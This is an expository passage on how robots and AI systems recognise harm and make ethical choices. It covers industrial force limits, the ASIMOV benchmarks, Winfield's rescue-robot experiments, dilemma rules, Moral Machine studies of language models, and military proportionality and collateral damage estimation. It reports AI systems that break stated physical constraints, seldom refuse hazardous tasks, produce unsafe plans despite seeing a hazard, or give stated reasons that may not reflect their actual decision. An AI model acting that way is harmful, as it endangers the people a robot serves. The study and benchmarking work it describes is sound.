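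An analyst using the method takes one verb at a time and lists what a machine would have to track to recognise that kind of harm: the objects involved, their properties, the mechanism and the surrounding conditions. For "crush", the list might include two surfaces, a body part between them, a force pushing the surfaces together, and no way for the person to pull free. For "poison", it might include a substance, a route into the body, a dose, and a person whom that dose would hurt. The conditions matter because people also use these verbs for harmless acts, such as when a nurse crushes a tablet for a patient who has trouble swallowing.

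In Jebari and Greenberg's method, human analysts do this analysis with help from large language models. They demonstrate that people can carry out the method with current technology. The resulting lists are meant as foundations for harm ontologies, and using them in a working robot is still a proposal. Hutler and colleagues' article is theoretical, contains no data, and describes both the knowledge graph and a related "moral vision" system as unfinished. None of this work measures how many accidents a robot would avoid by using such a catalogue.

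The method may also miss harms that English has no everyday verb for. There are plenty of verbs for causing sudden injuries, but no everyday verb for leaving a patient in one position so long that they get pressure sores. An analyst who worked only from a list of verbs could easily miss this harm.

### Limits on force and pressure

Factory engineers have mostly treated harm as a physical load on the body and set a maximum for it, which avoids the question of what an object means to a person. A *collaborative robot* works beside people, usually without a fence, so it will sometimes bump into them. The international standard ISO 10218-2, revised in 2025, contains limits for these contacts.

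The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that the limits depend on the kind of contact. In *quasi-static* contact the robot clamps a part of the body, such as a hand, while in *transient* contact it pushes a part that is free to move. Force limits usually matter for broad surfaces such as a padded arm, and pressure limits matter for sharp-edged tools and workpieces. Both are necessary because the same force produces four times the pressure over a quarter of the area.

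An earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016, allowed a clamping force of up to 140 newtons on the hand, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. It allowed up to 110 newtons on the abdomen and 65 on the face. For a brief impact on the hand, it allowed twice the clamping force.

The pressure limits come from a pain experiment that researchers at the University of Mainz ran for the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV). DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how they fixed seated or standing volunteers in a test jig that pressed on 29 points on the body. At each point, the volunteer pushed a button on reaching the pain threshold. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), 100 volunteers took part, and the people writing the standards then selected pressure values from the spread of results.

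A presentation by DGUV (2024) puts the load limit at the 75th percentile of the pain threshold. This usually means that about three-quarters of the volunteers had reported pain at that load or a lower one, so a robot that obeys the limit can still hurt most people a little. The limit is meant to prevent injury. DGUV's scale runs from minor and usually reversible harms, such as bruises, to serious and usually irreversible ones, such as amputation. Medical-device makers also grade harms by severity in risk management. For a healthy worker, a limit near the onset of pain probably leaves a good margin before lasting damage. The margin may be much smaller for a nursing-home resident with fragile skin. The Mainz researchers chose their 29 points with workplaces in mind.

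The evidence for impacts is weaker. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that the impact limits in the 2016 specification came from surveys of the literature. The study therefore used a clinical trial to evaluate the pain that impacts cause.

An inspector can check these limits with an instrument, which gives them a practical advantage over a harm ontology. In *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*, the Danish Technological Institute offers to measure the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. The limits define harm entirely by measurement, but they cover only what happens when the machine touches someone. A robot that gently hands Sam a mug of boiling tea stays within every limit. A surgical robot could not use these limits for its scalpel, because a blade has to exceed the pain threshold to cut.

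### Models that judge an instruction

A *vision-language model* takes in pictures and text and produces text. Developers increasingly use such models to plan a robot's actions, and the same model can judge whether an action is dangerous. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of judgement *semantic safety*. It covers common-sense rules that nobody could list in full, such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove. The Google DeepMind team built the first ASIMOV benchmark to test it.

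One part of the benchmark starts with ordinary images of homes and offices. A model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, an image generator draws it in, and the model writes instructions for a robot in the altered scene. The model under test has to decide whether each instruction is undesirable. The answer can depend on the robot's job: grasping the chainsaw to cut a table leg might be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dining table. Another part is based on hospital injury reports and includes a man slicing carrots on a mandoline without the guard.

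The model agreed with human judgements most often, 84.3% of the time, when its prompt included a "constitution", meaning a set of behavioural rules in plain language. The best-scoring constitution was generated by a model from data and outperformed both human-written rules and no rules. The whole collection contains almost three million instructions, but only 1,140 human labels. "Desirable" is also broader than "safe", so some of the disagreements may have been about preferences rather than danger.

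*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which concentrates on physical injury. ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 written scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. The model must identify the most likely injury and its severity, decide whether the action would reduce the risk, and estimate how severe the injury would still be afterwards. Five people answered the questions for each scenario to establish the correct answers.

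In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on actions, with the top models scoring 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on the severity of what might follow it. They were also less accurate at recognising danger in the benchmark's 287 short videos than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at choosing the last moment to intervene. It was off by about three-quarters of a second on average, and in 56% of the videos it came within half a second of the human answer.

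The worst results came from a test of whether models stay within a robot's physical limits. For example, a prompt might state that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm, and the model must then point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of responses broke the stated constraint. The most common errors concerned the shape and type of the gripper. This matters for care robots because a model could correctly predict that a fall would injure someone and still choose a grip that drops them.

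Even the good scores warrant caution. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which the human raters disagreed, so the test leaves out many of the ambiguous cases. They also used Google's models to generate the scenarios, pictures and videos, which may have helped Gemini. Recognising a danger also does not guarantee that a robot will avoid it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes an early benchmark, SafeAgentBench, on which the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. On another benchmark, AgentSafe, many systems perceived a hazard but still produced an unsafe plan.

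Google DeepMind's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to this problem. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced it on 30 July 2026. It tests whether a planning model, which works with a separate model for movement, refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

On the same day, Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, reported that the company's new planning model outperformed its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid robot when somebody was near and resumed work once the area was clear. The violation rates from September 2025 are therefore probably out of date, although the company is assessing its own product. Hansen and Xu also report that the model identified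 when key events occur in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, which could easily be long enough to overfill a cup.

### Comparing the three

Suppose a care robot washes a man gently but leaves the door to the corridor open. Its force readings are within the limits, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably call it safe. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) replies to them that a safe machine can still act in ways that the people involved find immoral, and the open door is a good example. A harm ontology could flag it if an analyst had listed the relevant features, such as that the man is undressed and that passers-by can see him. A vision-language model might flag it without such a list, but ASIMOV-2.0 cannot test this because it scores only physical risks. Google DeepMind does apply some non-physical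 rules to its robots' speech, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) mentions policies against hate speech, sexually explicit content and the disclosure of personal information.

Force limits have an advantage with unfamiliar objects because a robot need not recognise what it has hit. However, they depend on the right measurements, and a new tool with a sharper edge can make the old measurements useless. A harm ontology does badly with an object missing from its graph, unless the camera can detect a property that the graph already includes. For example, a robot that had never seen a fondue pot could still treat it as dangerous if it could tell that the pot was hot. Vision-language models cover the widest range of objects because they have learned from so many pictures and texts, but they can be wrong about an unfamiliar object without giving any sign of it.

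Hutler and colleagues want robots to explain their decisions. A physiotherapy robot should be able to explain why it stopped bending a joint, including what harm it was avoiding. An ontology suits this well, since a technician can follow the links from the property to the vulnerability and correct a wrong one. A force limiter can record the exact load and limit, but not why the load was dangerous to that patient. Vision-language models give the most readable explanations. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, the model rejected an instruction to leave a lit stove unattended, cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first. Jindal and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning about physical constraints before answering, and they describe the result as transparent. Brophy's warning applies here, because a model's stated reason may not be what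 produced its answer. An investigator could get some evidence by editing the picture to show the stove turned off and checking whether the model still objected.

Developers can combine the methods. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes semantic reasoning about an action together with lower-level systems that avoid collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, since each has holes but a hazard is less likely to get through all of them. Layering works best where any layer can stop the machine without hurting anyone, as is usually true of a robot arm beside a conveyor belt. A robot lifting a patient out of a bath must also recognise the danger of stopping, because freezing at a doubtful reading would leave her hanging in the air.

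## Choosing whom to protect when not everyone can be saved

Even a care robot that recognises every danger around it may have time to reach only one of two residents who are about to fall at opposite ends of a corridor. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small version of this problem at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, using wheeled robots about the size of a hockey puck. They named the rescuer A, after Asimov, and used another robot, H, to stand in for a human.

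The danger was a hole that existed only in software, 60 cm square, in an arena about two metres across. H could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. But H turned away from obstacles, so A could save H by blocking its path.

### How the robot picks a move

A's software included a simulator, which Winfield calls a *consequence engine*. Every half-second, it took the position and heading of each robot and tested about 30 possible next moves for A. For each move, it predicted the following ten seconds, assuming H would continue in a straight line. This was possible because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. It needed more computing power than A could carry, so it ran on a laptop, and a motion-tracking system supplied the positions.

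The software then scored the predicted danger to A and to H. Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simplified version that has four moves. A safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision 4, and a fall into the hole 10.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
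| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the software picks a move that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it picks the move with the lowest danger score for the person. Here it picks "ahead right" because 4 is lower than 10, and the robot bumps into her. Winfield and colleagues compare this to Asimov's First Law, including the inaction clause.

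The working robots used a more graded score. The software gave points to each of 30 target positions around the hole, with more for those nearer A's own destination. When it predicted a fall, it added a stronger term that favoured positions near the robot in danger. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the method as a weighted sum, with the software choosing the position that has the highest total. A programmer could therefore make A more or less likely to turn away from its own destination by changing one weight.

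On its own, A went round the hole in every run. With H present, it left its route and intercepted H every time. Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) reports that in 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both three times, and neither 14 times. The paper's percentages match these counts, with at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%.

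### Why the robot dithered

Winfield saw from videos of the failures that robot A had had time to save one of the others, but it had started towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither. Its software repeated the whole calculation every half-second and kept no record of the previous choice, so a slight change in the positions could reverse the ranking. The successes depended a good deal on luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, and so the software sometimes predicted one fall before the other. According to *The Robot's Dilemma* (Deng, 2015), A usually went first to whichever robot was slightly closer.

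Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a respectable reason, but without a rule the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 runs. A coin toss would probably have saved somebody nearly every time, provided the software stuck to the result. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that finds two harms exactly equal picks one at random and does not reconsider.

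Later versions only partly fixed the problem. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the software as explicit rules and ran it on a five-by-five grid. The software added up the harm to all the people, kept only the moves with the lowest total, and picked the one that took the robot nearest its destination. Person 1 never fell into the hole and person 2 sometimes did, although nobody had decided that person 1 mattered more. The robot's opening move always took it to the same corner, and if both people then walked towards the hole, the hole lay between the robot and person 2. Dennis and colleagues note that a random choice among equally good opening moves would have changed the outcome.

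Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the method to humanoid robots. Their software enforced its best option only if that option's desirability score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best's. This margin prevented needless switching over tiny differences, but it didn't commit the robot to a rescue it had begun. Their published trials had one person at risk. In three of five trials with two people at risk, the humanoid robot still changed course, and Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, calls it "pathologically indecisive".

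The hesitation may have done less damage in the humanoid trials. According to a caption in *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016), the indecisive robot in one such trial "can save them both". The rescuer's relative speed is a likely explanation. In the one-person trials, the humanoid rescuer could walk more than twice as fast as the robot it was protecting, whereas A was only about 1.4 times as fast as H.

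The obvious remedy is to make the robot finish one rescue before it considers another, unless the first becomes hopeless, but it would still need a way to choose whom to rescue first.

### Four rules and one fire

Suppose smoke is filling a hospital ward and a robot has time for one action. Room 1 has two very ill patients, each with a 10% chance of surviving without help. Room 2 has four stronger patients, each with a 40% chance. Everyone in the room the robot goes to will survive. The robot could instead close a shutter, which would keep the smoke out of both rooms but send it into a stairwell, where it would kill a cleaner who is otherwise safe.

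| Action | Each patient in room 1 | Each patient in room 2 | Cleaner | Expected survivors out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to room 1 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Go to room 2 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 5.2 |
| Close the shutter | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |

*Save the greater number.* The robot closes the shutter. If the shutter is broken, it goes to room 2.

*Help the worst off first.* The robot goes to room 1, where the patients have the least chance. Closing the shutter would also rescue them, but it would leave the cleaner worse off than anyone else. A programmer could write this rule as "maximin", which finds the lowest chance anyone has under each action and picks the action where that chance is highest. The lowest chance is 40% if the robot goes to room 1, 10% if it goes to room 2 and zero if it closes the shutter.

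*Give each person an equal chance.* The robot tosses a coin to choose between the rooms, leaving out the cleaner because he needs no rescue. Each patient then has a 50% chance of rescue, but the chance of survival is 55% in room 1 and 70% in room 2. To equalise survival, the robot would have to go to room 1 with a probability of 60%, which would give all six patients a 64% chance of surviving.

The rule *never harm one to save others* excludes the shutter but leaves open the choice between the rooms, so one of the other rules must settle that choice. Hutler and colleagues recommend this strict rule for hospitals, but proportionality in the law of war does not impose it on weapons.

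The greater-number and worst-off rules need only predicted outcomes, which a simulator can supply. This is partly why Winfield's robots judge by consequences. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* points out that software can estimate consequences, and that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or virtues. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, quotes a moral philosopher who would grant only that Winfield's robot attends to "one kind of moral consideration". The ban on harming also requires information about how each outcome comes about.

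Some philosophers would soften the ban with the *doctrine of double effect*. Deng explains that under this doctrine, deliberately inflicting harm is wrong even if it leads to good, but harm that is only a side effect may be acceptable. One test is to take the cleaner out of the model and see whether the plan still works. The shutter would still save six patients, so his death is not the means of saving them, and the robot might be permitted to close it, which the strict rule forbids. If the robot had to push him into a vent to block the smoke, the plan would fail without him. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) surveys a logic program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya that applies the doctrine to the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one.

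Winfield's group also tried taking responsibility into account. In some experiments the robot calls out "danger!" and lets the person walk on if they reply that they have understood. This suits a competent adult who knows about the hole, but it would not help with the fire, because nobody on the ward has chosen to be there.

### Whether the numbers count

With the shutter broken, most people would probably send the robot to room 2. The philosopher John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that nobody has a general duty to save the larger group. In his main example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth of it each. Taurek thought that David would be entitled to take the drug if he owned it, and that a friend of David's could give it to him without wronging the five.

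Taurek also had a more fundamental argument about what each person stands to lose. David will lose his life without the drug, and so will each of the five, but nobody will lose five lives. Taurek therefore thought that the five deaths don't add up to a greater loss in the way that the values of five burning vases add up for their owner. He would toss a coin to give all six people an even chance.

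The argument from ownership offers a hospital little guidance. David may favour himself, and his friend may favour him, but a robot that serves every patient on the ward has no such friendship to justify favouring one of them. The argument about loss is harder to answer.

The best-known reply is in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which builds on work by Frances Kamm. If each room has one patient, a coin toss is fair. If a second patient is then added to room 2 and the robot still tosses a coin, she can object that it is treating the case as if she were not there. To give her life the same weight as the others, the robot must let her presence break the tie in favour of room 2. She makes this complaint on her own behalf, so the reply seems to avoid adding up losses.

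Taurek's defenders can answer that the coin toss does take account of her, because it gives her the same chance as everyone else. Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that she breaks the tie only in combination with the patient beside her, which looks like adding up after all. Some philosophers prefer a weighted lottery, in which the robot would draw one of the six patients' names and go to that person's room. Room 2 would then have a two-thirds chance of being chosen.

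A hospital has a further reason to count, because it writes the robot's policy before any fire. Suppose the six patients don't yet know which rooms they will be in. Each has a 70% chance of surviving if the robot will go to room 2, 65% if it will toss a coin, and 60% if it will go to room 1, so all six have a reason to choose room 2. This seems a better argument for counting than Scanlon's, at least for machines, but it has two weaknesses. First, if very ill patients always go into smaller rooms, they know in advance that the policy works against them. Second, if people also didn't know whether they would be a patient or the cleaner, the same reasoning would favour closing the shutter. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to add the ban on harming as a separate rule.

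### Who should set the weights

Winfield and colleagues wanted ethicists involved, but ethicists disagree even about whether four people outweigh two. Owners could choose instead. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Owners would presumably choose to protect passengers at the pedestrians' expense. Adjustable settings can also be abused, and Winfield reports that it was surprisingly easy to make his ethical robot aggressive.

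The largest attempt to consult the public is the Moral Machine, a website about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes. The researchers varied the number of characters and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether the characters were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve. They could then estimate how much each factor changed the likelihood that people would spare a character.

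The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The preference for the young was weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the "Western" cluster of North America and much of Europe. In the "Southern" cluster, mostly Latin American, people had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. People in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group.

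There are good reasons not to turn these answers into rules. The respondents were volunteers, with young, educated men heavily over-represented. The website also forced them to choose whom to spare, and Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people, when given the option, chose to have a car treat men and women, or young and old, equally. A widely shared preference, such as the one for sparing characters of higher social status, may also be unjust. Awad and colleagues thought that policymakers could depart from the public's views but should know when they were doing so. Germany has already departed from those views with a statute that forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics.

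Other researchers have nevertheless built decision software from such data. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to model how each would vote on a new dilemma, and had the software combine the predicted votes. In medicine, Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients, differing in age, drinking habits and general health, should get a kidney. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) turns the answers into weights for a program that matches donors with patients, but uses them only to choose between plans that arrange the same number of transplants. This limits the influence of the public's preferences, which can't reduce the number of people who get a kidney, but a patient who drinks heavily may still miss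 out on one because survey respondents favoured other patients.

### Language models on the same dilemmas

A robot that uses a language model to plan its actions may have preferences about whom to save that nobody chose. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on Moral Machine dilemmas. Proprietary models, and open ones with more than ten billion parameters, came fairly close to human preferences. Newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models overemphasized particular principles. The human preferences came from visitors to the Moral Machine website, so the comparison has all the problems of that sample.

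*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that agreement with human preferences varied considerably between languages. A hospital robot might therefore rank the same patients differently depending on whether a nurse spoke to it in English or Urdu.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so they could reverse their advice when the researchers rephrased the question. These studies tested models that are now fairly old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a designer who wants to use one of the four rules would do better to write it into the software than to hope that a model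 has learned it from its training data.

### From dilemmas to risks

Many engineers think this attention to dilemmas is misplaced. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use. A real robot on a smoky ward would not know that the patients' chances were 10% and 40%, or that the shutter would work. Even in Winfield's arena, H did not travel in a perfectly straight line, and A coped only because it kept updating its predictions. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Noah Goodall proposed that designers of automated vehicles should think about managing risk. A car rarely has to choose between two certain deaths, but it constantly adjusts its speed and distance from other people, and each adjustment slightly changes someone's risk.

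This describes the engineering fairly, but a moral choice remains. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan make this point in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019) using the example of a bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a car that protects the people inside but makes a collision more dangerous for pedestrians. A driver who fits one isn't choosing a victim, but over thousands of crashes it shifts deaths from people in cars to pedestrians.

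A hospital could face the same issue when it sets a speed limit for robots that deliver urgent blood. Suppose that at the higher limit, two patients a year die waiting for blood and the robots knock down nine people, who each break a hip. At the lower limit, four patients die and three people break a hip. The hospital has to choose whether to favour patients in the operating theatre or frail people in the corridors, even though the robots never have to choose between two identifiable people on any journey.

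*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes software that combines the rules from the fire example in a weighted sum. The software compares possible paths by the risk each would impose on everyone nearby. It considers the total risk, how equally the risk is spread, how much falls on the person worst affected, and who is responsible for the danger. If the risk to the worst-affected person has a low weight, the car may accept a high risk to one cyclist in return for a small reduction in risk for each of several passengers.

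## How weapons weigh civilian deaths against military gain

Makers of weapon software have less freedom than carmakers to decide how to weigh one person's risk against another's, because the law of war already settles part of the question. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. What these rules require can be seen in the earlier case of the armed drone, which finds a crew about to fire rockets at a town and a family living beside the launch site.

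Under the rule of *distinction*, a force may aim its attacks at fighters and military objects but never at civilians. The drone may therefore target the crew and the launcher. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker who is unsure of someone's status must treat that person as a civilian.

The family may still die in an attack on the crew. The rule of *proportionality* forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces the full wording, which covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property.

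The rule of *precautions in attack* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it turns out to break the other rules. They must also give a warning where circumstances permit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) presents these rules as separate requirements, so a strike on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The report of an ICRC expert meeting likewise says that incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. If the family is about to leave for market and the crew needs another hour to prepare, an immediate drone strike is unlawful even if the family's deaths would not have been excessive.

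Pocar notes in *To What Extent Is Protocol I* that the United States and Israel are among the states that have not ratified the Protocol. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck hold that proportionality is part of customary law, which applies to all states, and that it covers civil wars as well as wars between states. If they are right that it is customary law, proportionality still binds states that have not ratified the Protocol.

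Software can help with some of the questions that these rules raise much more than with others.

| Question about the strike | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Are the men beside the truck loading rockets? | A fact, which a sensor can get right or wrong |
| How many people in the house would the blast kill? | A forecast, which investigators can check afterwards |
| How many deaths in the town would the strike prevent? | A forecast about something that will not happen if the strike works, so nobody can check it directly |
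| How much is the military advantage worth? | Mostly a value judgement |
| Would the family's deaths be excessive? | A value judgement |
| Is it feasible to wait until they leave? | Partly a forecast, and partly a judgement about how much risk the attacker should accept |

Even distinction requires legal judgement as well as facts. A camera might show that a boy is carrying water to the crew, but it can't establish whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting.

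### Estimating civilian deaths

Armed forces forecast civilian deaths through a procedure called *collateral damage estimation*. Planners generally check the target against a *no-strike list* of protected places and estimate who will be nearby and how far the weapon's effects will reach. They also look for ways to reduce the harm, such as using a smaller weapon or striking at a different hour. If the estimate is still high, a more senior officer has to decide whether to strike.

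Much of this is record-keeping. The US Department of Defense's *Damage Estimate Methodology* (2015) requires the list of protected sites to include hospitals, schools, refugee camps, dams and religious buildings, and staff must check each target against the latest version. The automated tools need accurate locations, and according to the instruction, coordinates from some satellite imagery are too coarse for them. When analysts have no list of targets or areas of interest to guide them, they start with the national capital and leave towns of fewer than 20,000 people until last. This is a reasonable use of scarce time, but it makes a village clinic more likely than a city hospital to be missing from the list. Software that relied on the list would then treat the clinic as an ordinary building.

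Estimating how many people are in a building is harder. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the trade publication Defense Daily that his team used old census figures, which built an error into the models. People also move during a war, so a flat that housed four before the fighting may hold a dozen after relatives arrive from a bombed district.

On 17 March 2017, American forces dropped a guided bomb on a building in Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers on its second floor. According to the Defense Department's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State group, or ISIS, had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigation concluded that he would not have approved it if he had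 known. Even a perfect model of the bomb's blast would not have predicted these deaths without information about the explosives and the civilians.

Forecasts improve when people compare them with results, but this probably does not happen often. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to measure how much a particular estimation tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the US Joint Staff, strongly disagreed because he had seen differences between predicted and actual harm. Garlasco claimed that nobody ever checks predicted deaths against actual ones, because American ground investigations in Afghanistan had stopped in 2015.

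Any comparison also needs a reliable count of the dead. The US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) includes cases in its report on 2025 if it judges that civilian casualties were more likely than not. If investigators see a 40% chance that a strike killed a family, the department therefore leaves it out. About four in ten such strikes would have killed a family, but a program trained on the official count would treat all ten as harmless.

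### Casualty cut-offs

A *casualty cut-off* is a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is forbidden. The American version was the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", or NCV. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes it as the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause without approval from senior leaders. The standard for coalition air strikes against ISIS was at one time "NCV = 0".

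Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel, traces the cut-off for civilian deaths to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer blocked the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. He told Defense Daily that the command later held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that commanders could answer such objections. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later limits varied with the target. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

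The limit was not very strict. When Gersten needed it to be 14 or 15, he telephoned his superiors, sometimes in the middle of the night. He says that General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, always told him to do what he thought best. In such a case, the officer had to pause and account for the decision, but the limit did not prevent the strike.

The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, and its spokesman said the cut-off had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the number was lower. That is plausible, although commanders may also set lower numbers in less intense campaigns, which would produce the same pattern. David Deptula, a retired air force general, objected that a limit of zero was stricter than the law and lengthened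 the war against ISIS, giving the group more time to commit atrocities. His objection depends on the deaths that a strike would prevent, which a cut-off does not take into account.

For the same reason, a cut-off cannot replace the proportionality test. A limit of five civilian deaths would allow a strike that kills four to remove one unimportant lookout, which may well be excessive, and rule out one that kills ten but prevents a massacre, which may be lawful. The French forces' joint centre for doctrine (CICDE, 2014) calls damage estimation a decision-support tool, not a restrictive framework.

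A programmer would also have to decide which figure to compare with the limit. Consider two strikes with the same military value.

| | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | 2 deaths for certain | 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 20 |
| Mean number of deaths | 2 | 2 |
| Worst case | 2 | 20 |
| Cut-off of 5 applied to the mean | Passes | Passes |
| Cut-off of 5 applied to the worst case | Passes | Barred |

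In a thousand such strikes, A would kill 2,000 people and B about the same number, so a commander who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer A. One reason for caution with B is that its mean depends on the 10% figure, which planners are likely to get wrong. If the true chance were 30%, the mean would be 6 and B would fail both tests. However, B usually kills nobody, while A always kills two people.

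A worst-case rule would bar almost every bombing in a city unless it ignored very unlikely outcomes, because almost any bomb there could conceivably hit hidden explosives and kill a hundred people. Somebody would have to choose the probability below which an outcome no longer counts. If that cutoff were 15%, strike B would pass again. The treaty's phrase "may be expected" does not settle whether a programmer should use the mean, the worst case or something in between.

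A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. A force that carries out 500 strikes, each expected to kill four civilians, would stay under a limit of five per strike but kill about 2,000 civilians overall.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to put these rules inside a weapon is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built as a prototype in 2009 with US Army funding. The name comes from James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin's version sat between the software that proposed an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and worked as follows:

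1. It turned sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checked the statements against a list of prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking cultural property. A single violation was enough to block the attack.
3. It looked for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there was none, it blocked the attack even though no prohibition applied.
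4. It searched through the available weapons and release positions, discarded any that would break a prohibition, and estimated the deaths and damage from the rest.
5. It compared the estimated harm with the target's "military necessity", a score from 1 to 5.
6. It either permitted the attack with the chosen weapon and position or vetoed it, and reported the reason for a veto.

The prohibitions from the law of war were in long-term storage, and changing one required permission from two people. Rules for a particular mission were stored separately and could change each time. The governor also required a positive obligation to fire, so a weapon with this governor would not fire merely because nothing forbade it.

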